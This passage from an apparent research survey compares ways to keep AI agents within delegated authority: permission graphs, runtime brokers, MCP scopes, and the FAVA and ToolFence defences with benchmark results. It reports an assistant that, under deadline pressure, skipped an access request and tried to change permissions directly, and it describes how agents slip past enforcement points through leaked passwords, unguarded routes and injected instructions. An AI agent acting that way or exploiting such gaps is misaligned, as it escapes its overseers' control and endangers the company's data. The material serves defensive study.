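An experiment could measure what lookahead adds to a guard that already has memory, on paths such as A's route to D. Each step would have to pass its own check, and only the full sequence would cause harm. Pandey and colleagues' calendar test is similar, but it compared guards with and without memory, and the guard that succeeded was already set up to track the right total.

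A better test would use pairs of simulated companies. In both, A receives the same task and requests the same role, and each action is permissible on its own. In one company P can read customer records, and in the other it can read only build logs. The experimenters would run each pair with each of three monitors: one that has no memory, one that remembers actions and has a list of forbidden combinations, and one that searches the current graph before each grant. Half of the dangerous combinations would be missing from the list. They would count the harmful sequences that succeeded and the harmless tasks that failed.

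Part of the result is predictable. A monitor that observes only A's actions can't distinguish the two companies when A requests the role if the combination is missing from the monitor's list. It must either let the harmful sequence continue or obstruct the harmless task. Lookahead can distinguish the companies if its graph contains the edge from P to D.

The experiment alone couldn't show how many dangerous combinations real companies leave off their lists. Measuring that would require lists written by administrators who hadn't seen the test cases, and graphs from real organisations. If the lists covered nearly every path the search found, lookahead would add little except false refusals. It would also take 299 runs without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

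## Whether the enforcement point sees every gain of authority

Lookahead protected D because A's request for "release" reached the monitor. Suppose instead that an old build log that A is allowed to read contains a working password for identity P. A copies the password, installs its database client and reads D. The monitor has nothing to examine, because A never asked for a grant. The 09:00 graph has no edge from A to P either, because a password in a log file is not a permission record.

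Runtime guarantees such as Zhu and Wang's rely on complete mediation, and graphs rely on complete records. Neither condition holds in the password case. The choice between the methods therefore depends partly on how often each condition fails in real companies, and on what happens when it does.

### Closing every other route

Complete mediation, which *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), holds only if the agent cannot act without going through the check, so a company has to isolate the agent as well as install the check.

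The condition is that every route from A to D passes through an enforcement point, so deleting the enforcement points from a complete map of routes should leave no path from A to D. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a test of this kind that covers only the routes in a versioned inventory. To show that its mediation of D is complete, a company therefore needs a complete list of the ways into D, but it does not need to map everything A could reach.

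A sound protocol doesn't guarantee that every protected action is checked either. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a component accepts only valid grants from the claim that every path to the protected effect goes through such a component. The first depends on the protocol and the second on how the company has deployed it. An agent can bypass a correct check through an unguarded administrative interface, another tool, a credential it holds independently, or a component that ignores grants.

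Whether a monitor sees a gain of authority depends largely on where it sits. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors in the software that dispatches tool calls register only the actions an agent declares. If an agent calls a permitted tool that runs a script, such a monitor checks the call but not the connections the script then opens. *Kairos* puts its monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment, where all data enters and leaves.

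*ZeroGate* (2026) recommends that an operator test the deployment by calling the protected service with the agent's real credentials, then switching the gate off and confirming that no other worker can perform the operation. Many companies might prefer to start with a trial in which the gate only logs its decisions. That can reveal missing routes, but it can't show that the gate would have stopped anything.

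### What happens when an assumption is false

If an edge is missing, the graph shows no path where one exists, and the security team may leave open a route it would otherwise have closed. The graph's other findings can still be correct, and no existing control has become weaker. If an enforcement point is missing, the agent can reach D by the unguarded route, so refusals on the guarded routes no longer protect it. Neither error sets off an alarm, and an enforcement log without violations could mean either that the agent behaved well or that it bypassed the check.

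An agent can bypass a check even when no attacker is involved. In a November 2026 Biometric Update article, *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, described a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and, within seconds, tried the endpoint that changes permissions.

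Vuppala doesn't report whether that attempt succeeded. A check inside the request form would have missed it, because the assistant never submitted the form. But if the assistant's account had the right to change permissions, that right was a permission record, and a graph could have shown it before the test began.

Vuppala recommends a design in which the assistant's own connection can look up access but can't change it. A separate service holds the credential for changes and acts only on an approval in the company's records. Before release, he would give the assistant the same urgent request, let it try to grant access directly, and confirm that the application rejects the attempt and the user's permissions stay the same. His account is a single anecdote, so it can't establish how often agents do this. The problem also occurs outside tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that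 their agents had reached external systems without authorization.

### Four attacks on a default runtime

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model writes. They ask whether the agent can still be kept within the authority that someone delegated to it. They consider four attacks:

- **Confused deputy:** injected text steers an agent into misusing authority that it legitimately holds.
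- **Replay:** an attacker steals a credential and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Escalation:** injected text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- **Compromised subagent:** an attacker takes over a subagent that received more authority than its part of the task requires.

From these they derive eight requirements:

| | Requirement | Attacks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
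| R1 | Cryptographic evidence traces every delegation to a person's grant | Deputy, subagent |
| R2 | Each delegation can only narrow authority | Deputy, escalation, subagent |
| R3 | A credential works only for the program that received it | Replay |
| R4 | Credentials expire quickly | Replay, escalation |
| R5 | Keys and secrets change automatically | Replay |
| R6 | Revocations reach the enforcement points promptly | Deputy, subagent |
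| R7 | A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its delegation | Helps investigators with all four |
| R8 | Infrastructure outside the model makes the authorization decisions | All four |

Dantuluri and Sundi regard R8 as the crucial one, since an attacker who controls the model also controls any decision the model makes.

They then built a default runtime to represent common practice. Its main agent receives one broad credential that works for anyone who holds it, and passes it unchanged to subagents and tools. The model decides which actions to allow. All four attacks succeeded, which was certain in advance because the runtime meets none of the eight requirements. The example still shows why credentials passed on unchanged are hard to monitor. When A gives S a copy, no service issues anything, so a broker has no acquisition to check. Afterwards, D can't distinguish A's requests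 from S's.

The evidence on existing systems is of three different kinds:

| System | What Dantuluri and Sundi did | Attacks that the defaults don't prevent | Requirements the defaults meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | All four | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected its code | All four | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected its code | All four | None |
| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 | Analysed the specification | Three, with partial protection against replay | R4, and five others in part |

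The first three are frameworks for building agents, and none is presented as an authorization system. Developers can add their own checks, so the results describe the defaults, not what companies run. The LangGraph test used a scripted agent, so it shows that the framework carries out calls beyond the task, but not how often a real model would make them. The protocol's ratings are the least certain because a second table in the paper, which compares nine standards, gives it different marks for key rotation, revocation and audit.

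To close the gap, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines of Python. At each delegation, it issues a new token that is narrower than the last, expires soon and works only for the receiving program. It also checks every tool call without consulting the model. The broker blocked the four attacks and 11 further attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised subagent could perform 1.5 actions on average, against all 8,100 with the broad credential. The 8,100 follows from giving the subagent a credential for everything. More usefully, the 1.5 depends on the size of the task and would not grow with the company.

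One attack succeeded, as expected. The broker accepts a request from an attacker who can present both the victim program's identity and its token.

These tests show what happens to calls that reach the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi ran it in a test environment with abstract actions and no live model, and have not yet connected it to the frameworks, so the tests assume that every call reaches it. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the test code. They believe that no standard mandates R8, and they call it a property of the deployment. Each company therefore has to establish mediation for itself.

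### How an agent gets more scopes during a task

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A client in the agent's application sends requests to servers that offer the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, contains the current rules for access, which are optional. A server that communicates with its client through standard input and output, as local servers do, should take its credentials from the environment instead of following these rules.

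Servers that clients reach over the web should follow the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, which build on OAuth. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass the client's token on to another service. To call that service, the server needs a separate token from the service's own issuer.

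A token lists scopes, which are named permissions. Suppose A reaches build service B through an MCP server, with a token for the scope "start jobs". At 09:40 it asks for a job as P, and this happens:

1. The server refuses with an "insufficient scope" error and names the scope that the operation needs, here "choose identity".
2. A's client combines this scope with all those it requested before, and asks the authorization server for a token that covers the whole set.
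3. The authorization server consults the user if necessary, then issues the token or refuses.
4. With the new token, the client repeats the original request, but no more than a few times.

If Rₙ is the set of scopes the client has requested so far and Cₙ is the set the server now names, the next request is for

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ Cₙ.

The union prevents the client from losing permissions it still needs. But it also means that the set never shrinks from one request to the next, even after A finishes the work that needed an earlier scope. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the revision, lists this accumulation among the points the revision clarifies.

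This kind of acquisition is easy to mediate because every new scope comes from the authorization server. That server could apply a ceiling and refuse "choose identity" for A. The specification doesn't require a ceiling, since it leaves the server's inner workings to its operator.

Two other changes affect monitors. Web requests must now name the operation and the tool in their headers, so a gateway can limit particular operations without reading the message body. Servers reject requests whose headers and body disagree. But Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of sessions, so a monitor that limits what an agent holds in one session now needs another way to tell which calls belong together.

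A server can also gain authority while the client's token stays the same. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced URL mode elicitation, in which a server sends the user to a web page, for example to authorise the server's access to another company's service. The credential never passes through the client. According to the proposal for the feature, the existing rules covered access from client to server but not from server to third party. If the user approves access to D, A can read D through the server using the same token as before. Since July, a server may prompt the user only while handling a request from the client. A monitor in the client can therefore link the prompt to one of A's calls, but it can't determine what the new credential allows.

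### Authority that appears without a grant

The next table compares four sources of authority that may not appear in the usual records. It distinguishes checks made when A acquires something from checks made when someone uses it.

| Source | Graph | Ceiling on new grants | Check at acquisition | Check at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in a file or log | Only if the collector looks for secrets | Doesn't apply, because nobody makes a grant | Misses it, because A only reads a file | Registers the request, and can refuse it if A also needs a live grant |
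| Token checked by an outside service | Only with the provider's records | Applies if the request goes through the company | Registers it if a broker obtains the token | Only if the traffic goes through the company's gateway |
| Subagent at another provider | Usually stops at the provider | Covers what A hands over, but not what the subagent obtains there | Same as the ceiling | Registers its requests to D |
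| Tool with its own credentials | Only with an edge from the tool to the identity it uses | Applies if it covers that identity | Registers the tool's installation at most | Registers the tool, but not necessarily A |

**Credentials in files and logs.** Agents often run where credentials are stored. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that many frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that scripts in agent skills (packages of instructions and code) inherit access to local credential stores, and that developers may accidentally write keys to logs. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

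A plain password check at D would let A in. D could refuse if it also required proof of a live grant for A's current task, or if the credential worked only with a key that A can't copy. Ganesan proposes a separate program that keeps such keys in secure hardware and signs requests on the agent's behalf. Any service that accepts only signed requests gets complete mediation as a by-product, because the agent can't sign them itself. The agent could still use an old password to get into any service that accepts it. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

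When an agent presents a token to another company's service, that company decides whether to accept it. The organization running the agent can't install a guard there, but it can keep the token in a broker, as Zhu and Wang propose, or send all of the agent's traffic through a gateway. If the agent holds the token itself and has an open internet connection, the organization may learn of the access only from the service's logs, if at all.

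**Subagents at other providers.** S may run at another provider. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that authorization in MCP can span several organisations. A can give S a narrow token, and D can enforce the token's limits wherever S runs. But S's provider may also give it other credentials, which neither the company's graph nor its broker would record. MCP's rules don't help much here. Dantuluri and Sundi found no requirement in them that each delegation between agents be narrower than the last.

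Some tools use their own credentials. An MCP server, for example, can reach other services with an API key from its environment, and Stack Overflow (2026) explains that the specification does not cover the details. If A gets data from D through such a tool, a monitor records A's call to the tool and D records a request from the tool, but neither record shows that A caused D to release the data. The ban on passing tokens along protects the tokens but also keeps A's token from reaching D, so the tool would have to state whom it is acting for. OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard, allows this by recording both the tool and the party it acts for in the new token.

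A graph that includes the tool's identity can do better than a guard at D in this case. SpecterOps includes such identities by drawing edges from agents to the identities they act as. A guard at D does better with the password, because it can require a live grant without knowing where A found the password. A company can therefore leave some gains of authority unrecorded, as long as it checks every use and can tell who caused it.

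### Measured coverage

Measuring the share of acquisitions of authority that pass through an enforcement point in real deployments could settle the question, but none of these studies reports it. The closest figures are counts of servers or routes.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the public internet:

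| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the servers without authentication that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names and addresses. The researchers could fully test 119 of the OAuth servers, and every one had at least one flaw. Eighty-one of them also had delegated access to other services, so authority that a client's own token doesn't show seems to be common.

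These figures suggest that many servers lack a sound check, but they don't show what share of acquisitions happen without one. A demonstration server with no users counts as much as one that thousands of agents use. The search also left out servers inside company networks, and a company may have put its own gateway in front of a server that does no checking itself.

The other figure comes from *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026), which lists the routes from an agent to the rest of a research operating system that Son wrote. Of 59 routes, 43 pass through his gateway. Ten need no decision because they only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. The other six reach resources without a check. The gateway therefore covers 43 of the 49 routes that need a decision, or 88%. An earlier version of the paper claimed 100% of 123 routes, but Son withdrew that claim after a recount. If Son could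 overestimate the coverage of a system he wrote himself, a company with many suppliers can probably overestimate its own coverage too.

A company could make its own estimate by comparing its services' logs with the broker's records. If agents present 500 different credentials to those services in a month, and 400 of them appear in the broker's records, the broker has mediated 80% of the credentials used there. The true share for all acquisitions could be lower, because agents may also use credentials that bypass the broker at outside services whose logs the company lacks. To compare the broker with the graph on the same events, the company could then check how many of the 500 credentials had an edge in its graph when an agent used them.

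Many tasks can be exposed even when a high share of acquisitions pass through the broker. If 99% do and a long task involves 50 acquisitions, the chance that at least one bypasses the broker is about 39%, assuming that the gaps occur independently. That assumption doesn't hold for an attacker who has found an unguarded route, because they can use it every time.

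## Whether an agent's needs can be known before the task starts

Most of the difficulties so far arise because A gains authority after its task has started. If the company could list at 09:00 everything A would need, it could grant that and refuse every later request. The 09:00 snapshot would then stay accurate until the task ended, apart from gaps such as passwords in log files. If nobody can write such a list, A's authority must grow during the task, and someone or something must decide whether to allow each addition.

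How well an agent's needs can be predicted depends largely on the task. Someone who asks A to publish version 4.2 of a program can predict that A will need the role "release" and won't need to run anything as P. It is much harder to predict what A will need to find out why the nightly build fails, because the cause could be a coding error, an expired certificate or a full disk.

### The case for listing roles and tools in advance

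In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft advises companies to give each agent its own identity, explicit roles and a preconfigured manifest of the tools it may use. Each role should match a small unit of work, such as "create a draft ticket". If an agent both investigates and repairs in the same workflow, it should use different roles or tools for reading and writing.

Microsoft gives an example of what happens when a team doesn't follow this advice. The team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the agent's first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which also requires write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than it intended and rarely reviews it again. Microsoft's guidance would require a new approval whenever a workflow changes this much.

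A list of an agent's permissions can exist before its first task. In the documentation for Agent 365, its product for managing agents, Microsoft describes how security teams write policy templates, such as packages of access rights, and IT staff apply them when they bring an agent into service.

Microsoft's guidance recommends a minimal baseline role, temporary elevation when a workflow requires more, and an automatic return to the baseline afterwards. Designers therefore decide in advance which rights an agent could need, but not when it will need them. An attack-path graph with eligibility edges could then include all of these rights before the agent's first task. But Microsoft gives no figures on how often designers anticipate every right an agent needs.

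### The case for authority that follows the task

Three months later, Microsoft announced a design that relies less on predicting what an agent will need. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presented it as part of a plan to treat agents like employees who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes Abdo's principle that "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority."

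The Dynamic Permissions component gives an agent rights for one approved task and only for as long as the task requires. According to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, the agent starts with no standing permissions and never receives more than its user has. Its rights can shrink or end as the task changes, while the user keeps theirs. Some higher-impact actions can require a person's approval.

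The user's rights limit what A can access, but how well that limit protects D depends on the user. If a developer who can't read D gives A its task, A can't get a token for P at 09:40. If a database administrator gives A the same task, the limit allows the token, and D is safe only if the system correctly decides that the task doesn't require it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* doesn't explain how the system makes that decision.

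An agent with the right permissions can still cause harm if it reads a malicious instruction. Microsoft therefore linked Dynamic Permissions to two other features. Dynamic Agent Risk continuously assesses each agent from signals such as its network activity, the resources it can reach, and signs that its actions no longer match the user's intent. Dynamic Conditional Access then restricts the agent in proportion to the risk. In Help Net Security's example, an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated. The system stops it from approving expenses but lets it keep reviewing them. If the risk rises further, the system can isolate or stop the agent.

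One of the milder responses, blocking writes but allowing reads, would suit the expense agent but wouldn't protect D.

### What Microsoft had released by December

A preview of Dynamic Permissions appeared in Entra in November, and it does less than the announcement described. In *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, Bradley (2026) found that the preview detects excessive permissions in supported business applications and can remove them. In *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access*, Nair (2026) writes that it helps administrators find agents with more rights than they need. Microsoft's December update (2026) listed two related features for roles that people activate on request.

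| Feature | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Permissions | Preview | Finds and removes excess rights; lets administrators list roles that no identity may hold together |
| Just-in-time access to application roles | Public preview | Replaces permanent assignments with temporary ones |
| A company's own checks during role activation | Generally available | Runs custom code before a role becomes active |
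| Dynamic Agent Risk and Dynamic Conditional Access | Announced in October, without dates in Help Net Security's report | Assess an agent's risk and restrict it accordingly |

The preview thus corrects starting grants that were too broad, while the announcement described agents that start with almost nothing. Bradley stresses that the new page doesn't show the whole process. In his test, the page marked one group as "Not applicable" and reported "Unable to check" for some applications. He expected almost nobody to adopt the feature as it was, though he wrote this on the day he first saw it.

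### Approvals that add up

Authority can also grow through incremental consent, in which an application requests each permission when it first needs it rather than all at the start. Users can judge each request more easily because they see it during the work that requires it. But the approvals usually remain in force after that work ends, as they do in the Model Context Protocol.

Suppose A's user approves one scope a day:

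| Day | Task | New scope | Scopes A holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Find a build error | Read build logs | 1 |
| Tuesday | Group complaints by cause | Read customer tickets | 2 |
| Wednesday | Announce a release | Send email outside the company | 3 |

By Wednesday A can email customer tickets to outsiders, which nobody approved, even though each approval was reasonable and each task needed only one scope. After n separate approvals there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of scopes, so ten approvals produce 45 pairs. Microsoft's July guidance describes the same problem in an agent with access to email, files, tickets and source code, where each integration looks low-risk on its own.

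An agent can also accumulate rights in Entra from several sources. Compass Security's *entra agent id from a security perspective* (2026) lists group memberships, directory roles, delegated permissions and application permissions. An administrator who withdraws a delegated permission may leave the agent with an equivalent right through a group.

The preview's rules on incompatible roles address part of this. In Bradley's example, an agent may have the role for creating invoices or the role for approving payments, but not both. Each rule covers two roles for one resource, so it doesn't seem to fit Wednesday's combination of tickets in one system and email in another. Ending each scope when its task ends would prevent the accumulation without a list of incompatible roles, provided that services also stop accepting the old tokens. Continuous access evaluation is meant to ensure that they do.

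### A permission graph from the task description

In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive an agent's limits from its task description. They first examined the instructions that developers write for coding agents in public repositories. Of these projects, 90% had rules about order, such as running the tests before committing a change, and more than 40% had nested or conditional rules, such as using the internet only to query an official service. The developers wrote these rules in advance, but whether a rule allows an action depends on what has happened by the time the agent attempts it.

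FAVA works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the task and records its purpose, the data and actions involved, any obligations, and where data may go. It links each entry to the text that supports it.
2. An ordinary program turns this record into a graph. The nodes are data sources, tool calls and destinations, with labels such as "secret". The edges show where data flows and which steps must come first.
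3. Before any action with lasting or outside effects, a solver checks the graph against the policy. (A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.)
4. A gateway blocks the action if the solver finds a violation. It also blocks the action if there is no violation but the record marks the task as sensitive or ambiguous.
5. The system adds each new event to the graph and repeats the check before the next such action.

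Let H[v, secret] mean that node v holds secret data, and let A[v, c] mean that v has capability c. A ban on sending secrets over the network and a rule that tests come before commits then look like this:

for every v, ¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, send]);

A[v, commit] ⇒ Seen(tests passed, v).

Labels travel along the edges. If A copies a secret customer record into a draft email, the draft becomes secret too. Adding more sensitive data can never reverse a refusal, but a successful test can, because it satisfies the condition for a commit. FAVA therefore lets authority grow during a task, but only when the agent meets a condition already in the rules. If the description leaves the scope unclear, no reviewer can add a permission.

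Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases, each of which it should either block or allow. The last column gives the score of a program that simply blocks everything:

| Benchmark | Violations blocked | Harmless cases allowed | Correct decisions | Correct if everything is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
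| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| All | 631 of 638 | 94 of 163 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

Overall, FAVA let through only seven violations, or 1.1%. But on OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, it allowed three of 72 harmless cases and did no better than a program that blocks everything. Its perfect score on the ActPlane traces is less informative than it looks, because it received the benchmark's own evidence about which steps broke a rule.

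The checker seems to work well when it has the right facts, but getting them from a task description seems to be the hard part. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the 76 errors. In one case, an agent had to write an apology that quoted an offensive remark. The language model treated the quotation as new abuse, so FAVA blocked the apology.

FAVA's scores measure decisions, so they don't show how many tasks an agent would complete. Most of its delay comes at the start, when it reads the task and builds the graph. This step took 18.9 seconds on average in one test and added 8.75% to the running time in another, which covered ten tasks. The checks after that added 0.3%, and the median check took less than a millisecond.

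### A plan that a reviewer may extend

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, also start with a plan but expect it to be incomplete. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email and attach a named file from a cloud drive. The agent may have to search the drive first, and a plan made from the request alone can easily omit that step.

ToolFence handles such a step as follows:

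1. Before the task starts, a language model that sees only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools writes a set of capabilities. Each specifies a tool, its effect, the stage of the task and how often the agent may use it.
2. The capability also restricts the details of a call. A detail may have to match the user's request exactly, or come from a particular field in another tool's output. Harmless details stay free.
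3. A monitor that doesn't use a language model checks every call against these capabilities and reserves one use before the call goes ahead.
4. If no capability covers the call, the monitor refuses it and records it as a proposal. The proposal gives the agent no authority.
5. A separate language model reviews the proposal. If it approves, the system adds a capability for that exact call, and the agent has to submit the call again and pass the monitor's checks.

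Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and a tool returns text containing an instruction to pay Mallory instead. Both payments use the same tool and amount, but the monitor blocks the second because Mallory isn't the recipient in the user's request.

In the running example, the plan for publishing version 4.2 might include one job under the default identity. At 09:40 the request for P would become a proposal, and the reviewer should find that publishing doesn't require P. An attacker could try to change that judgement by writing in several build logs that release jobs only work as P. Li and colleagues report that such attacks sometimes led the reviewer to approve overly broad capabilities.

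They tested ToolFence on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. ASB also plants malicious instructions in an agent's memory, AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps, and MCPTox puts it in tool descriptions. The table gives the results with the model Qwen3-max, first without a defence and then with ToolFence:

| Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
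|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| ASB | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |

In a subset of 200 AgentDojo runs, the mean time rose 63%, from 6.31 to 10.3 seconds. The long attacks in AgentLAB were the hardest to stop, and they still succeeded in 38.3% of cases with Llama 3.3 70B.

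Another experiment compares a fixed plan with one that can grow. Li and colleagues removed the reviewer, so the agent had to manage with the initial capabilities. They ran this test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, under attack:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Reviews per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Fixed plan | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
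| Plan that the reviewer may extend | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| Reviewer judges every call, no plan | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |

Letting the plan grow raised completion by 8.5 percentage points and successful attacks by only 0.3. This is the most direct evidence here that a list made at the start leaves out necessary steps. It comes from one benchmark and one agent model, and a stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote the plans, might have left out fewer steps.

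Li and colleagues also tested how specific a grant must be to block unauthorised proposals. They checked 285 such proposals against increasingly specific grants. A grant that named only the tool allowed 89% of them. Adding the source of the details cut this to 81%, adding the stage of the task to 41%, and adding a limit on uses to 1.8%. All four versions allowed every legitimate proposal. The researchers had deliberately included proposals that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier call, so the size of each drop depends partly on their choice of cases.

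All five proposals that got past the most specific grant came from one task, in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's. No check on where a detail came from could catch this, because the account came from the user.

These grants also suggest that an agent's needs can be predictable in form even when the exact values aren't. A user who asks an agent to pay a bill doesn't have to know the account number, because it is enough to specify beforehand that the number must come from the bill.

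### What each error costs

An incomplete list of permissions causes refusals, and a generous one leaves the agent with rights it never uses. Help Net Security's *Securing agentic AI with intent-based permissions* (2025), an opinion piece, says administrators often grant too much to avoid breaking workflows, while strict limits can block useful work and frustrate users. Administrators have a reason to be generous, because a refusal interrupts somebody at once, whereas an unused right does no harm until someone misuses it.

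A simple calculation shows when a permission belongs on the initial list. Let p be the probability that the task will need it, R the cost of refusing it when the task does, and G the expected cost of granting it when the task doesn't. On average, withholding the permission costs pR and granting it costs (1 − p)G. Granting it in advance is therefore cheaper when

p > G / (R + G).

Suppose a refusal costs $10 in lost time, and an agent misuses an unnecessary right once in 10,000 tasks. If a leak of D would cost $1 million, G is $100, and the company should grant access in advance only if the task is more than 91% likely to need it. If a leak of build logs would cost $1,000, G is ten cents and the threshold is about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't use one policy for all permissions. It could grant access to build logs freely and still make agents ask for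 D.

If asking during the task costs only $1, that dollar replaces R in the comparison. The threshold for granting access to D in advance then rises to 99%, and the threshold for build logs rises to about 9%. This assumes that whoever answers the request refuses it whenever the task doesn't need the permission.

### How carefully people approve requests

Little evidence supports that assumption where people give the approvals. Li and colleagues, citing an Anthropic article about its coding agent, write that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. They add that frequent prompts can lead to approval fatigue. This is one reason they use a language model as the reviewer.

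A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose users receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and accept 980. They may have refused exactly the 20 harmful ones, or accepted all 20 and refused 20 legitimate ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and measure what share of the planted requests people accept. They would also have to test whether that share rises during the day.

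The number of requests depends heavily on the design. If a company ran 500 tasks a day and people handled the reviews in Li and colleagues' experiment, the extensible plan would produce 450 requests, or almost four hours of work at 30 seconds each. Reviewing every call would mean 1,400 requests and nearly 12 hours. A good initial list helps even when incomplete, because it leaves people fewer requests to judge.

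### Counting complete lists

Measuring how often a list made at the start of a real task includes every permission the task needs would largely settle the disagreement. Bouras and colleagues' test of predicted ceilings came close to measuring this, but it covered only one kind of task.

A larger study would have a person or a model write the list of permissions before each task and then freeze it. The agent would do the task in an isolated copy of the company's systems, with broader permissions than those listed, while the researchers recorded which ones it used. Some of these might be unnecessary, since an agent may read an irrelevant file or take an indirect route. The researchers would therefore repeat each task with only the listed permissions and see whether the agent could still complete it.

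A study of whether an agent's permissions can be listed before a task starts should measure how often the list covers a whole task, as well as how often it includes each necessary permission. If a list includes each necessary permission with a probability of 95%, and a task needs 20 of them, the list has only about a 36% chance of being complete, assuming that omissions are independent. The study should also count the listed permissions that no successful run needed, because a list of every possible permission would always be complete.

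If about 90% of lists were complete, a random sample of roughly 385 tasks would be enough to estimate that share to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. Each kind of task would need its own sample of that size, because an average across routine releases and open-ended investigations would not describe either kind accurately.
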